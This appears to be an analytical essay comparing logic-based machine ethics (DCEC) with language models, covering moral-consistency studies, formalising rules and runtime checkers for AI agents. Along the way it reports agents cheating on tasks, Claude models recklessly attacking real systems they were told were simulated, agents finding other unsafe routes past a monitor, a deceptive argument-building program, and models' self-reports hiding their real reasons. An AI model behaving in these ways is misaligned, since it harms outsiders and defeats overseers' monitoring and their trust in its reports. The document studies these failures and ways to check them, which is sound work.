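| Choosing between two hospital programmes | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Total | 9 of 36 (25%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

The paper prints an overall rate of 22% for the outcome prompts, but its own figures for the individual models give 19%.

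Even these rates may overstate the inconsistency. In the paper's worked example of the dementia case, one prompt criticises lying to the woman and the other criticises telling her the truth. Both then ask "Is this morally correct?", so they ask about opposite acts. Llama answered the first by saying that it depends on motives and consequences, and the second by saying that it depends on how honesty weighs against protecting her from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote each answer as an "if and only if" statement and combined the two. They counted a conflict because one side described a fact and the other an obligation, but this mismatch does not yield a contradiction, which requires both a statement and its negation.

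In the library example, Llama's output described sharing money with smaller branches as "morally correct". The formula represented this as an obligation, although a morally correct choice may be only permissible. The study's results therefore depend on how someone translates English into logic, which is also a difficulty for DCEC.

Other experiments don't depend on such a translation. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added text with no bearing on the moral question. Negative text made every model tested choose rule-breaking actions more often, although for two models the effect was not statistically significant in the more ambiguous cases. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) induced emotions in seven models, which could reverse up to 20% of their yes-or-no moral judgements. Emotional text affects ShadowProver only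 if someone writes it into the premises.

The more capable models in the emotion study were harder to sway, and longer reasoning also seems to help. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several ways the form of a question can bias a verdict. On a scale where zero means no bias, the largest bias reported for Claude Opus 5 was 0.321 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the same measure fell to 0.023 with reasoning at its maximum. Unsteadiness is therefore a weaker objection to the best current models than to small ones. But a steady verdict can still be wrong, and these experiments do not show how often the models would be steady on cases as intricate as those the doctrine of double effect was meant to settle.

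### "Can't reason validly"

Members of the founding group have been much harsher about language models. Konstantine Arkoudas, who co-wrote both the 2006 proposal and the first paper on the cognitive event calculus, tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023). It solved none of them, and he called it "utterly incapable of reasoning". He also pointed out that no algorithm can solve every reasoning problem, because first-order logic is undecidable. That limit applies to ShadowProver as much as to a language model.

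Arkoudas thought it implausible that a language model would ever reason as well as a trained engineer, but he did not rule it out and said people should test each system on its merits. Later systems have done far better, so the 2023 result is now weak evidence of what learned systems can do. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on true-or-false logic questions, and found a significant improvement once models reasoned at length before answering.

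In October 2023, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presented the slides *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs* to a US intelligence research agency. They argued that "LLMs of today can't reason validly", that intelligence analysis requires valid reasoning, and that language models are therefore dangerous assistants to analysts. The first premise was about the models of 2023 and is no longer true as a general claim. It is still true that a model may reason badly without any warning. This supports checking a model's reasoning, as they proposed, but it doesn't show that a logic should replace the model.

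The group was still harshly critical of language models in 2024. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* criticises Galactica, a language model that invented references for scientific papers, and argues that an AI's outputs should come with arguments that a program can check. Bringsjord (2024), in *On the Dark (Linguistic) Arts Practiced by Today’s Large Language Models*, accuses such models of lying, flattery and sophistry, calls the approach "incurably dark" and says AI should not be built on it. Searches found nothing by the group about language models from 2025 or 2026, so its published case predates the models now in use.

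Systems that reason in explicit logic can also deceive people with sophistry. The 2024 paper describes the Lying Machine, a logic-based program by co-author Micah Clark. The program stores one set of claims as true and a separate set as what its audience believes. It then uses a psychological theory of human error to construct arguments that will look valid to that audience, whether or not they are. People found these arguments persuasive even when they also saw valid rebuttals.

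### Reasons that someone can check

The logicists also have an argument that does not depend on how capable the models are. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hold that a machine has learned something only if it ends up with knowledge, which requires a true belief and a justification that the machine can express and others can examine. By this standard, they say, most "deep learning" is not learning.

Whether a system learns matters less than whether it can justify its decisions, which is a reasonable demand in ethics. A patient who is refused a painkiller should be able to find out why. Language models readily generate reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord raised this problem in 2017. Double effect depends on what an agent intends, and anyone who asks an opaque system about its intentions has to trust that it reports them honestly.

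DCEC has an advantage here because the steps in its proof are the ones that produced the verdict. But the proof doesn't justify its premises. The trolley proof, for example, assumes that the agent ought to save the two people on the track. A robot's premise that a third person is standing nearby may also come from a neural network that interprets camera images, which can't provide the kind of justification the logicists require.

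The demand that people be able to survey the justification may also be too strict. Nobody needs to read every line of a very long proof if a program has checked each step. People could trust a moral proof on the same basis, although a patient would probably still want a short explanation.

### Can a machine learn double effect?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord doubted that a principle as intricate as double effect could be learned with the methods of 2017, and said the matter "remains open to question". Their example of two self-driving systems helps explain the doubt. Both systems hit a dog, but only one intends to kill it, so a machine that learned only from recordings of their behaviour could not tell which one had complied with the doctrine.

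Language models learn from much more than behaviour. Their training text describes what people intended and includes philosophers' statements of the doctrine and their arguments about it. A user can also put the doctrine in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples.

The 2017 paper itself cites evidence against the doubt, a large study in which people's choices in moral dilemmas followed double effect whatever their background. If ordinary moral judgement follows this pattern, people's writing about right and wrong probably reflects it, and a model trained on that writing could learn it.

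The two cases that DCEC has passed would be a poor test of whether models apply the doctrine *reliably*, because trolley problems are so widely discussed that a model could simply recall the usual answers.

### What a proof guarantees

Logicists have a stronger case when failures must be extremely rare, because a proof can rule them out without test runs, provided that its premises are true. If a model's true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n test runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than one run in a million, testers would therefore need about three million runs without a violation, all of them similar to real use.

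Learned agents still cheat on some tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, tested how often they do so across 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But the large differences suggest that design and training matter a great deal, which is some evidence against the claim that the whole approach can't be fixed.

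Some failures have affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

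It is tempting to conclude that a logic would have prevented this. But suppose that a DCEC agent had been given these premises:

1. If a target is simulated, the agent may attack it.
2. This target is simulated.

The agent can validly prove that it may attack, but premise 2 is false and the attack hits a real company. Γ ⊢ φ guarantees only that φ follows from Γ. The agent could have used the evidence that the target was real only if someone had written premises describing such evidence. A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing if the rule contains a mistake, as the printed version of F1 does.

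A logic would help more if a model recognised that an action was wrong and took it anyway, because a prover that had to approve every action could block it. The prover could derive that the attack was forbidden from a ban on attacking real companies and the fact that the target was real. Someone would still have to write a premise that the command counted as an attack. Cutting off the network connection would have been a much simpler way to keep the Claude models out of real systems, and it needs no operators for belief or duty. These incidents are therefore a good argument for controls outside the model, but not for DCEC in particular.

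DCEC also has no failure rate to compare with Gray Swan's figures, because the group has not published results for it as an agent that does long software tasks. A system that cannot attempt such tasks would avoid cheating on them for that reason alone.

### Principles from logic, facts from learning

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, take a position between the two camps. They say that Bringsjord's group was, as far as they know, the first to represent ethical principles explicitly in deontic logic. They also agree that learning alone is not enough, because facts about how people behave cannot by themselves show how people *ought* to behave. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to make racist remarks. Choosing better teachers does not fully solve the problem, since studies have found that even professional ethicists' judgements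 are biased.

Kim and colleagues separate ethical principles from facts. Philosophers supply the principles, which logicians write as formulas. Applying a principle to a planned action produces a "test proposition", a factual claim that must be true for the action to be ethical. A learned system can then judge whether the claim is true.

Suppose a hospital robot plans to sound the fire alarm whenever a corridor is crowded, so that people will move. A Kantian generalisation principle requires, roughly, that a plan would still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons adopted it. Here the test proposition is that people would still leave the corridor if every robot did this. A system trained on data about human behaviour would probably predict that people would soon ignore the alarm, and the plan would then fail the test.

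This improves on the trolley experiment, where people typed in the agent's duty, because the verdict now comes from a general principle and a fact that someone can investigate. But the learned system may get the fact wrong, and then the verdict is wrong too.

The argument about "is" and "ought" is also weaker against current models than against Tay. Training a model on written principles gives it normative premises as well as facts about behaviour. Those principles still need to be justified, but so do the principles in a logic. Kim and colleagues briefly explain why theirs are reasonable and leave the full defence to other philosophers. Their proposal usefully makes it easier to see where a moral assumption enters, but it doesn't show that the assumption is correct.

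### A fair comparison

No published study appears to have run DCEC and a language model on the same cases. A fair comparison would need cases new to both. *MoCa* (2023), a study of causal and moral judgement in language models, offers a starting point because it classifies cases by features such as whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Researchers could vary those features in unfamiliar settings, such as hospital wards or flood rescues.

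Before any system is run, a panel of philosophers would apply a written version of the doctrine of double effect to each case. This would test whether the systems apply a given doctrine correctly, not whether the doctrine is right. People outside both teams would write the DCEC formulas without seeing the panel's verdicts. The study could then compare four conditions.

| System | What it receives | Purpose |
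|---|---|---|
| Language model | The case in English | Baseline |
| Language model | The case and the doctrine in English | Measures the benefit of stating the rule |
| Language model | The doctrine and the encoders' premises, translated back into English | Measures how much the encoders' work helps |
| DCEC | The encoders' formulas | Measures the benefit of formal proof, compared with the previous row |

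The third condition matters most because, without it, a win for DCEC might only show that the encoders had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

The researchers should also test how much each system's verdicts change with wording. The language model would answer several paraphrases of each case, and two people would encode each case separately for DCEC. Two natural encodings of the Marine's painful treatment gave opposite verdicts in the earlier example, which suggests that DCEC's verdicts might vary too. The researchers would record the hours spent on encoding and count timeouts separately from wrong answers. With 200 cases, they could measure an error rate of around 10% to within about four percentage points.

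Researchers should also test how the systems act, since a system that gives the right verdict may still act against it. Each system could control a simulated hospital robot that can finish its task faster by breaking a rule. DCEC would need other software to plan and carry out the robot's actions, and the language model should have the same software. The researchers could count how often each robot broke the rule and how often it failed to give a patient help that the rule allowed.

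## Can the calculus and language models be combined?

A language model could write the DCEC formulas that people now write by hand, or a prover could use the calculus to check the actions that a language model proposes. Gordon (2025), who works on logic-based AI, is hopeful about the first idea. Gordon expects language models to be very good at translating between ordinary language and logic, and considers this one of the hardest problems in applying formal logic.

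### From an English rule to a formula

If a hospital wants its robot to follow the rule "do not share a patient's record unless the patient agrees", the work could go as follows.

1. A person writes the rule in English.
2. A language model proposes several formulas that reflect different readings of it.
3. A parser rejects any formula that breaks DCEC's grammar, such as one that puts a fact where a duty needs an action.
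4. A prover applies each remaining formula to test cases for which people have already agreed on the right answer.
5. Another model translates the formulas back into English, and a person compares the results with the original rule.

For any patient p, the model in step 2 might propose these two formulas:

- **Actual consent:** O(robot, t, ¬holds(consents(p), t), ¬happens(action(robot, share(p)), t))
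- **Known consent:** O(robot, t, ¬K(robot, t, holds(consents(p), t)), ¬happens(action(robot, share(p)), t))

Under the actual-consent formula, the robot ought not to share the record if the patient has not agreed, whereas under the known-consent formula, it ought not to do so if it does not *know* that the patient has agreed.

| Situation | Actual consent | Known consent |
|---|---|---|
| The patient agreed, and the robot knows it | No ban | No ban |
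| The patient agreed on a paper form that the robot has not seen | No ban | Ban |
| The patient has not agreed, whatever the robot believes | Ban | Ban |

The bottom row covers a robot fooled by a forged form. Knowledge implies truth in DCEC, so this robot only believes that the patient agreed, and it breaks both rules without being able to tell that it has. A third formula, with B (belief) in place of K (knowledge), would excuse it.

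The parser accepts all these formulas. Step 5 may not help much either, because "the robot must not share the record of a patient who has not agreed" and "the robot must not share a record unless it knows that the patient has agreed" both sound like fair versions of the original. The two rules differ in the case of the paper form, so somebody has to think of that case and decide what the hospital wants.

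The answer may depend on who is using the rule. An auditor who later finds the paper form can use the actual-consent formula to conclude that the hospital did not wrong the patient. But the formula is a poor guide for the robot when it must decide whether to release the record. If the robot's premises don't establish whether the patient consented, its prover can't derive the ban, and a checker that allows any action it can't prove is forbidden will allow the release.

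The known-consent formula also has a problem. None of the 2017 schemata lets a prover conclude that the robot doesn't know something merely because the robot has no evidence for it. Someone must enter the robot's ignorance as a premise, or the program must treat a failed proof search as ignorance. It would be safer to require a proof of K(robot, t, holds(consents(p), t)) before the robot shares anything, because the record would stay private if the prover missed a proof.

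### Formulas that parse but mean the wrong thing

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking the behaviour of AI agents. They found that language models' translations into formal languages usually have valid syntax but often the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a standard planning language had the correct meaning. In a simple case of the same problem, the models used in *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), a system that translates instructions for robots into temporal logic (a logic of what must happen before, after or until something else), sometimes invented nonsensical terms that still obeyed the rules for forming terms.

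Rules about what people must and may do are closer to DCEC's purpose. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into a logic of duties and permissions with exceptions. Experts had written 52 rules for the same text. One fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote 45, of which 36 matched an expert's rule in both condition and conclusion, so it missed or got wrong 16 of the experts' rules. The models always labelled duties, permissions and prohibitions correctly. Their errors were in what the rules covered and when they applied, which is also where the two consent formulas differ.

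The same code contains a clause much like the hospital's rule. It bars some suppliers from disclosing personal information about a complaint, except as required to manage the complaint with the industry ombudsman or with the customer's express consent. The sample answer that Horner and colleagues gave the models permits disclosure if the customer has consented, which is the actual-consent reading. It also imposes a duty to disclose if the ombudsman asks. The clause reads more naturally as an exception for the ombudsman than as a duty, so even the sample answer is debatable.

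In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to translate 443 university policy rules into first-order formulas with deontic operators. The model produced well-formed formulas for 79.2% of the rules. With a backup method for the rest, 90.5% of the rules became valid constraints that software could check. On a subset of 69 rules with test cases, the constraints scored 0.866 for correct behaviour, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses.

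The same model did much worse on lease contracts, where its score for recognising permissions fell to 0.038. Leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model tended to treat "shall" as the sign of a duty. A formula can be well formed even if it wrongly turns a tenant's right into a duty.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) tested how the choice of logic affects a language model and a prover working together on ethical and other arguments. GPT-4o with standard deontic logic (KD) had the highest success rate, 77.67%. Richer deontic logics with conditional duties were more sensitive to malformed formulas, particularly in bioethical cases. But Chisholm's puzzle leads to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, so the logic that is easiest for models to write may be a bad one for machine ethics.

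None of these studies translated anything into DCEC. It has more operators than any of the logics they used and very few published examples for a model to learn from, so error rates would probably be higher at first than in these studies. But GPT-4o and Mistral 7B are old models, and given recent progress in machine proof, syntax is unlikely to remain an obstacle for long.

Errors of meaning are harder to remove, partly because people disagree about the right formula. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that matches one expert 80% of the time may therefore be doing about as well as anyone could. It would also save a lot of work,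 since an experienced coder formalises only four or five pages a day.

Models can also copy mistakes from other material in the prompt. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote specifications for software, including faulty software. For only about a quarter of the faulty programs did the models write a specification that both parsed and matched the requirement. Specifications went wrong more often because the faulty program had misled the model than because they were too weak. If a hospital asked a model to formalise its privacy rule and supplied last year's disclosure logs as background, the model might write a formula that permits the violations recorded in those logs.

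### Translating back

A reviewer who can't read DCEC depends on step 5, so how it is done matters. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), a model that has never seen the original requirement translates the formula, because a model that had seen it might repeat its wording and hide the error. A separate model then judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. Amster and Baker note that this comparison is needed because a proof of a narrower property than the one requested will pass every other check.

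Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add another step. After translating a formula back into English, they formalise the English again and use a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on Texas transport and wildlife statutes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so the test picks out many of the bad translations. It can't catch a misreading that the model repeats. If the model always takes "unless the patient agrees" to mean actual consent, both formulas will contain that misreading and the solver will find them equivalent.

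The round trip would also raise false alarms in DCEC as published. Suppose one formula bans sharing if it is not the case that the patient is an adult and has agreed, and the other bans it if the patient is not an adult or has not agreed. These conditions are equivalent, but the prover cannot derive one ban from the other because the 2017 list of schemata dropped R15, the rule that let it swap one condition of a duty for an equivalent one. DCEC's designers could fix this by restoring the rule for conditions that are *provably* equivalent.

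### The calculus as a checker

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that developers could build a robot around their double-effect conditions or add the conditions as a layer on top of an existing system of any design, including a neural network. Benzmüller and colleagues also want an ethical reasoner to check an AI system's proposed actions. They hold that it doesn't matter whether the system is learned or logical, as long as the action passes.

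In their 2023 slides for the intelligence agency, Bringsjord and colleagues in the DCEC group also propose software that corrects or rejects a language model's reasoning while an analyst works with it. Their example involves a machine with two parts, a region with two ports, and two dates, and the question is whether the machine is in the region. The slides list DCEC among the platform's "research & experimental" systems, but the example problem seems to need only facts about parts, places and times.

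A double-effect layer also needs to know what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore set a "gray box" requirement. At any time, people must be able to state the following about the system, if true:

- what it intends or does not intend, as I(a, t, φ) or ¬I(a, t, φ);
- which actions are prohibited for it.

The name places such systems between black boxes, which take in observations and output actions, and white boxes, whose beliefs and intentions can all be inspected.

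The requirement is necessary because F3b, the condition on bad intentions, is met whenever no bad intention can be proved. A system that disclosed only its good intentions would pass both F3a and F3b.

### Reading the intentions of a planner

A classical planner meets the requirement easily. It starts from an explicit goal and a list of actions, each with the facts it requires (its preconditions) and the facts it adds or removes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the goal is to get a patient's blood sample to the laboratory, the checker can record that goal as the planner's intention.

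The checker must also know which effects are means to others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a test for plans, under which one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a *later* action adds the other effect. As printed, the test gives both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a robot sedates an unwilling patient, takes a blood sample that requires the sedation, and then delivers a painkiller to someone in the next room.

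- The sedation is plainly a means to the sample. But the action that requires the sedation is the same one that produces the sample, and an action doesn't come later than itself, so the test misses this.
- The sedation has nothing to do with the painkiller. But an action that requires the sedation comes before the delivery, so the test counts the sedation as a means to relieving the other patient's pain.

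The paper presents this as preliminary work. A better test could follow the chain of preconditions from each action to the next, since a planner's goal, actions and preconditions can all be read.

Systems that maximise a numerical reward are harder to check. Their only goal is a high total, and an agent may not intend every outcome it would score highly, as in the example of winning a million dollars. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding explicit goals and breaking the system's states into separate variables, so that a checker can tell good effects from bad. Designers would then have to change the system to suit the checker.

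### Reading the intentions of a neural network

A neural network has no explicit record of its goal. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, and even frameworks designed for language-model agents may not infer intentions from these weights. *Epi-Logic* (2026), for example, instead requires developers to write down an agent's task and constraints.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord distrust a network's reports of its own intentions because they may not be honest. The self-driving system that likes killing dogs could report that it only wanted to spare the human. Experiments on language models have often found that a model's stated reasons leave out things that affected its behaviour.

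Developers can instead represent intentions in the software around the model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which puts a language model inside a belief-desire-intention architecture. Programs of this older design keep explicit records of what the agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a check when a candidate goal becomes an intention, such as asking a human to approve it.

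A prover could read such records, and the system would then nominally satisfy the gray-box requirement. But the language model in ChatBDI updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions, so the record is still partly a self-report. The record would be better evidence if the surrounding software blocked any action that did not serve a recorded intention. A model with a hidden aim would then have to pursue it through actions that also served an approved one. *Epi-Logic* adds the sensible condition that at least one of the checker's sources of information must be neither produced nor passed on by the agent it monitors.

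The remaining option is to judge from behaviour, which is how people judge one another. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) treats this reliance on behaviour as a basic limit on cooperation between AI agents as well as between humans. A tester could put both self-driving systems on a simulated road with a dog at the edge and nothing else to avoid. The system that likes killing dogs would swerve towards it, if it behaved in the simulation as it does on the road. This test would give evidence about an intention, but F3a requires a proof, so someone would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough to use as a premise.

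### What today's checkers use

Most recent systems for checking AI agents avoid this problem by leaving intentions out. Dantas and colleagues found temporal logic in 13 of the 38 studies they reviewed, more than any other formal basis. They judged that monitoring agents as they run was the most mature way to enforce rules.

The system closest in spirit to DCEC is AgenticRei. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that intercepts each of an agent's actions and messages and reduces it to an actor, an action and a target. A rule engine outside the language model then permits or prohibits the action. The rules can also impose duties and waive them. For example, an agent may install software on a company's machine, but it must then notify the head of security. Any error or timeout leads to a refusal. Checking an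 action took less than 10 milliseconds, largely because the engine works out the consequences of its stable rules in advance and mostly has to look up the answer.

Other systems check the order of events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates timing rules into first-order logic and restricts the model's output so that it never includes a forbidden call. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the whole record of a run. Because the record is finite, VIGIL can expand each temporal rule into a formula without "every" or "some", and a solver can identify the events that broke the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies an existing monitor, MonPoly, to recorded attacks on agents.

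Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, designed their checker for military staff work. Its rules cover where data may be kept, the order in which things must happen, and what an agent may read or say. They give a good practical reason for external checks of any kind. Armed forces buy their models from vendors who keep updating them, so retraining a model to obey the rules is not an option.

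*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) is the exception, since it draws on a framework with operators for belief, intention and obligation.

| Source | What the system checks | Logic | Belief or intention operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Each action and its target | Deontic rules over a hierarchy of categories | No |
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | The order of actions | Temporal rules translated into first-order logic | No |
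| *VIGIL* | The record of a whole run | Temporal logic over finite records | No |
| *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | Recorded tool use | First-order temporal logic with time limits | No |
| Kekatos and colleagues | Location, order and content | A separate specification for each | No |
| *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* | A robot's plans | Defeasible deontic logic | Yes |

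The operators in the bottom row mainly rank an agent's attitudes. For example, a "social" agent is one whose obligations override its beliefs and intentions. Such a ranking describes how a designer wants the agent to reason, but it doesn't help anyone find out what a neural network intends.

These checkers have limits that DCEC would share. Agent-C achieved 100% conformance in its tests, but only to the rules somebody wrote. Checkers also depend on accurate records. A monitor can't enforce a ban on emailing patient data if the log doesn't show that the text of an email came from a patient's record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that rules about an agent's history require trustworthy records of where data came from.

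Blocking individual actions may not be enough either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Agent-C's developers report that their agents were at least as useful as before. Still, it suggests that checking intentions could help. If a checker could detect that an agent was trying to get a record out of the hospital, it could stop the whole plan instead of blocking one route after another. A rule against the outcome, whatever the route, would achieve much of the same effect without having to detect the agent's intentions.

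### Which rules need belief and intention?

The case for using DCEC in particular depends on how many rules a simpler checker can't express.

| Rule | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Do not share a record without consent | A consent form on file |
| Notify the head of security after installing software | A log of actions in order |
| Warn the doctor about an allergy unless the doctor already knows | An estimate of what the doctor knows |
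| Do not deceive a patient | What the robot believes, and what it wants the patient to believe |
| Cause harm only as an unintended side effect | What the robot intends |

The consent rule seemed to need the operator K, but a hospital can replace "the robot knows that the patient agreed" with "there is a valid consent form in the system", a simple condition that an auditor can inspect. Many institutional rules are probably like this. Kaewsawee and colleagues expressed their university's rules with only obligation, permission and prohibition, and found that none of the 443 required more than first-order logic. They weren't looking for rules about states of mind, though. A single predicate can represent a ban on *knowingly* submitting false information, but a person then has to decide outside the logic whether the student knew.

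*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) offers a simpler alternative to the calculus for duties that depend on someone's beliefs. It combines conditional duties with beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs and about the norms themselves. For example, **F**(share | ¬consent) forbids sharing if the patient has not agreed, and **F**(share | ¬B_robot consent) forbids it if the robot does not believe that the patient has agreed.

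Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose broken norms have the smallest total weight. Suppose the privacy rule has a weight of 5, and a duty to send an unconscious patient's record to the emergency doctor has a weight of 10. A robot with no evidence of consent would then send the record. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish decisions that are best according to the agent's beliefs from decisions that are best given the facts. The two can differ in the case of the paper form. If the robot wrongly believes that the patient refused, it will expect sharing to break the actual-consent rule, although it would not.

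The two kinds of decision coincide under certain conditions, which include that the agent's beliefs are true. When they do, software can efficiently translate the choice into a problem for a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the assignment of truth values that minimizes the total weight of violated constraints. The search always ends, as it does with other satisfiability solvers. The drawback is that the language has no quantifiers and cannot represent time or intentions.

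The remaining cases, deception and double effect, do depend on the agent's intentions. DCEC can express both, but if the agent is a neural network, nobody can reliably read its intentions. The calculus fits better where a planner chooses the robot's actions and learned components only handle vision and language. The robot's own goals are then recorded, and the only beliefs it has to infer are those of the people around it.

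DCEC could help such a robot handle consent, for example. If a nurse says that the patient has agreed, schema R12 lets the robot conclude only that the nurse believes this, so the known-consent rule still forbids sharing the record. A checker that looks for an entry marked "consent given" would release the record even if the nurse had made the entry because of a misunderstanding. The hospital could get much the same protection by recording who reported each consent and accepting only the patient's own signature.
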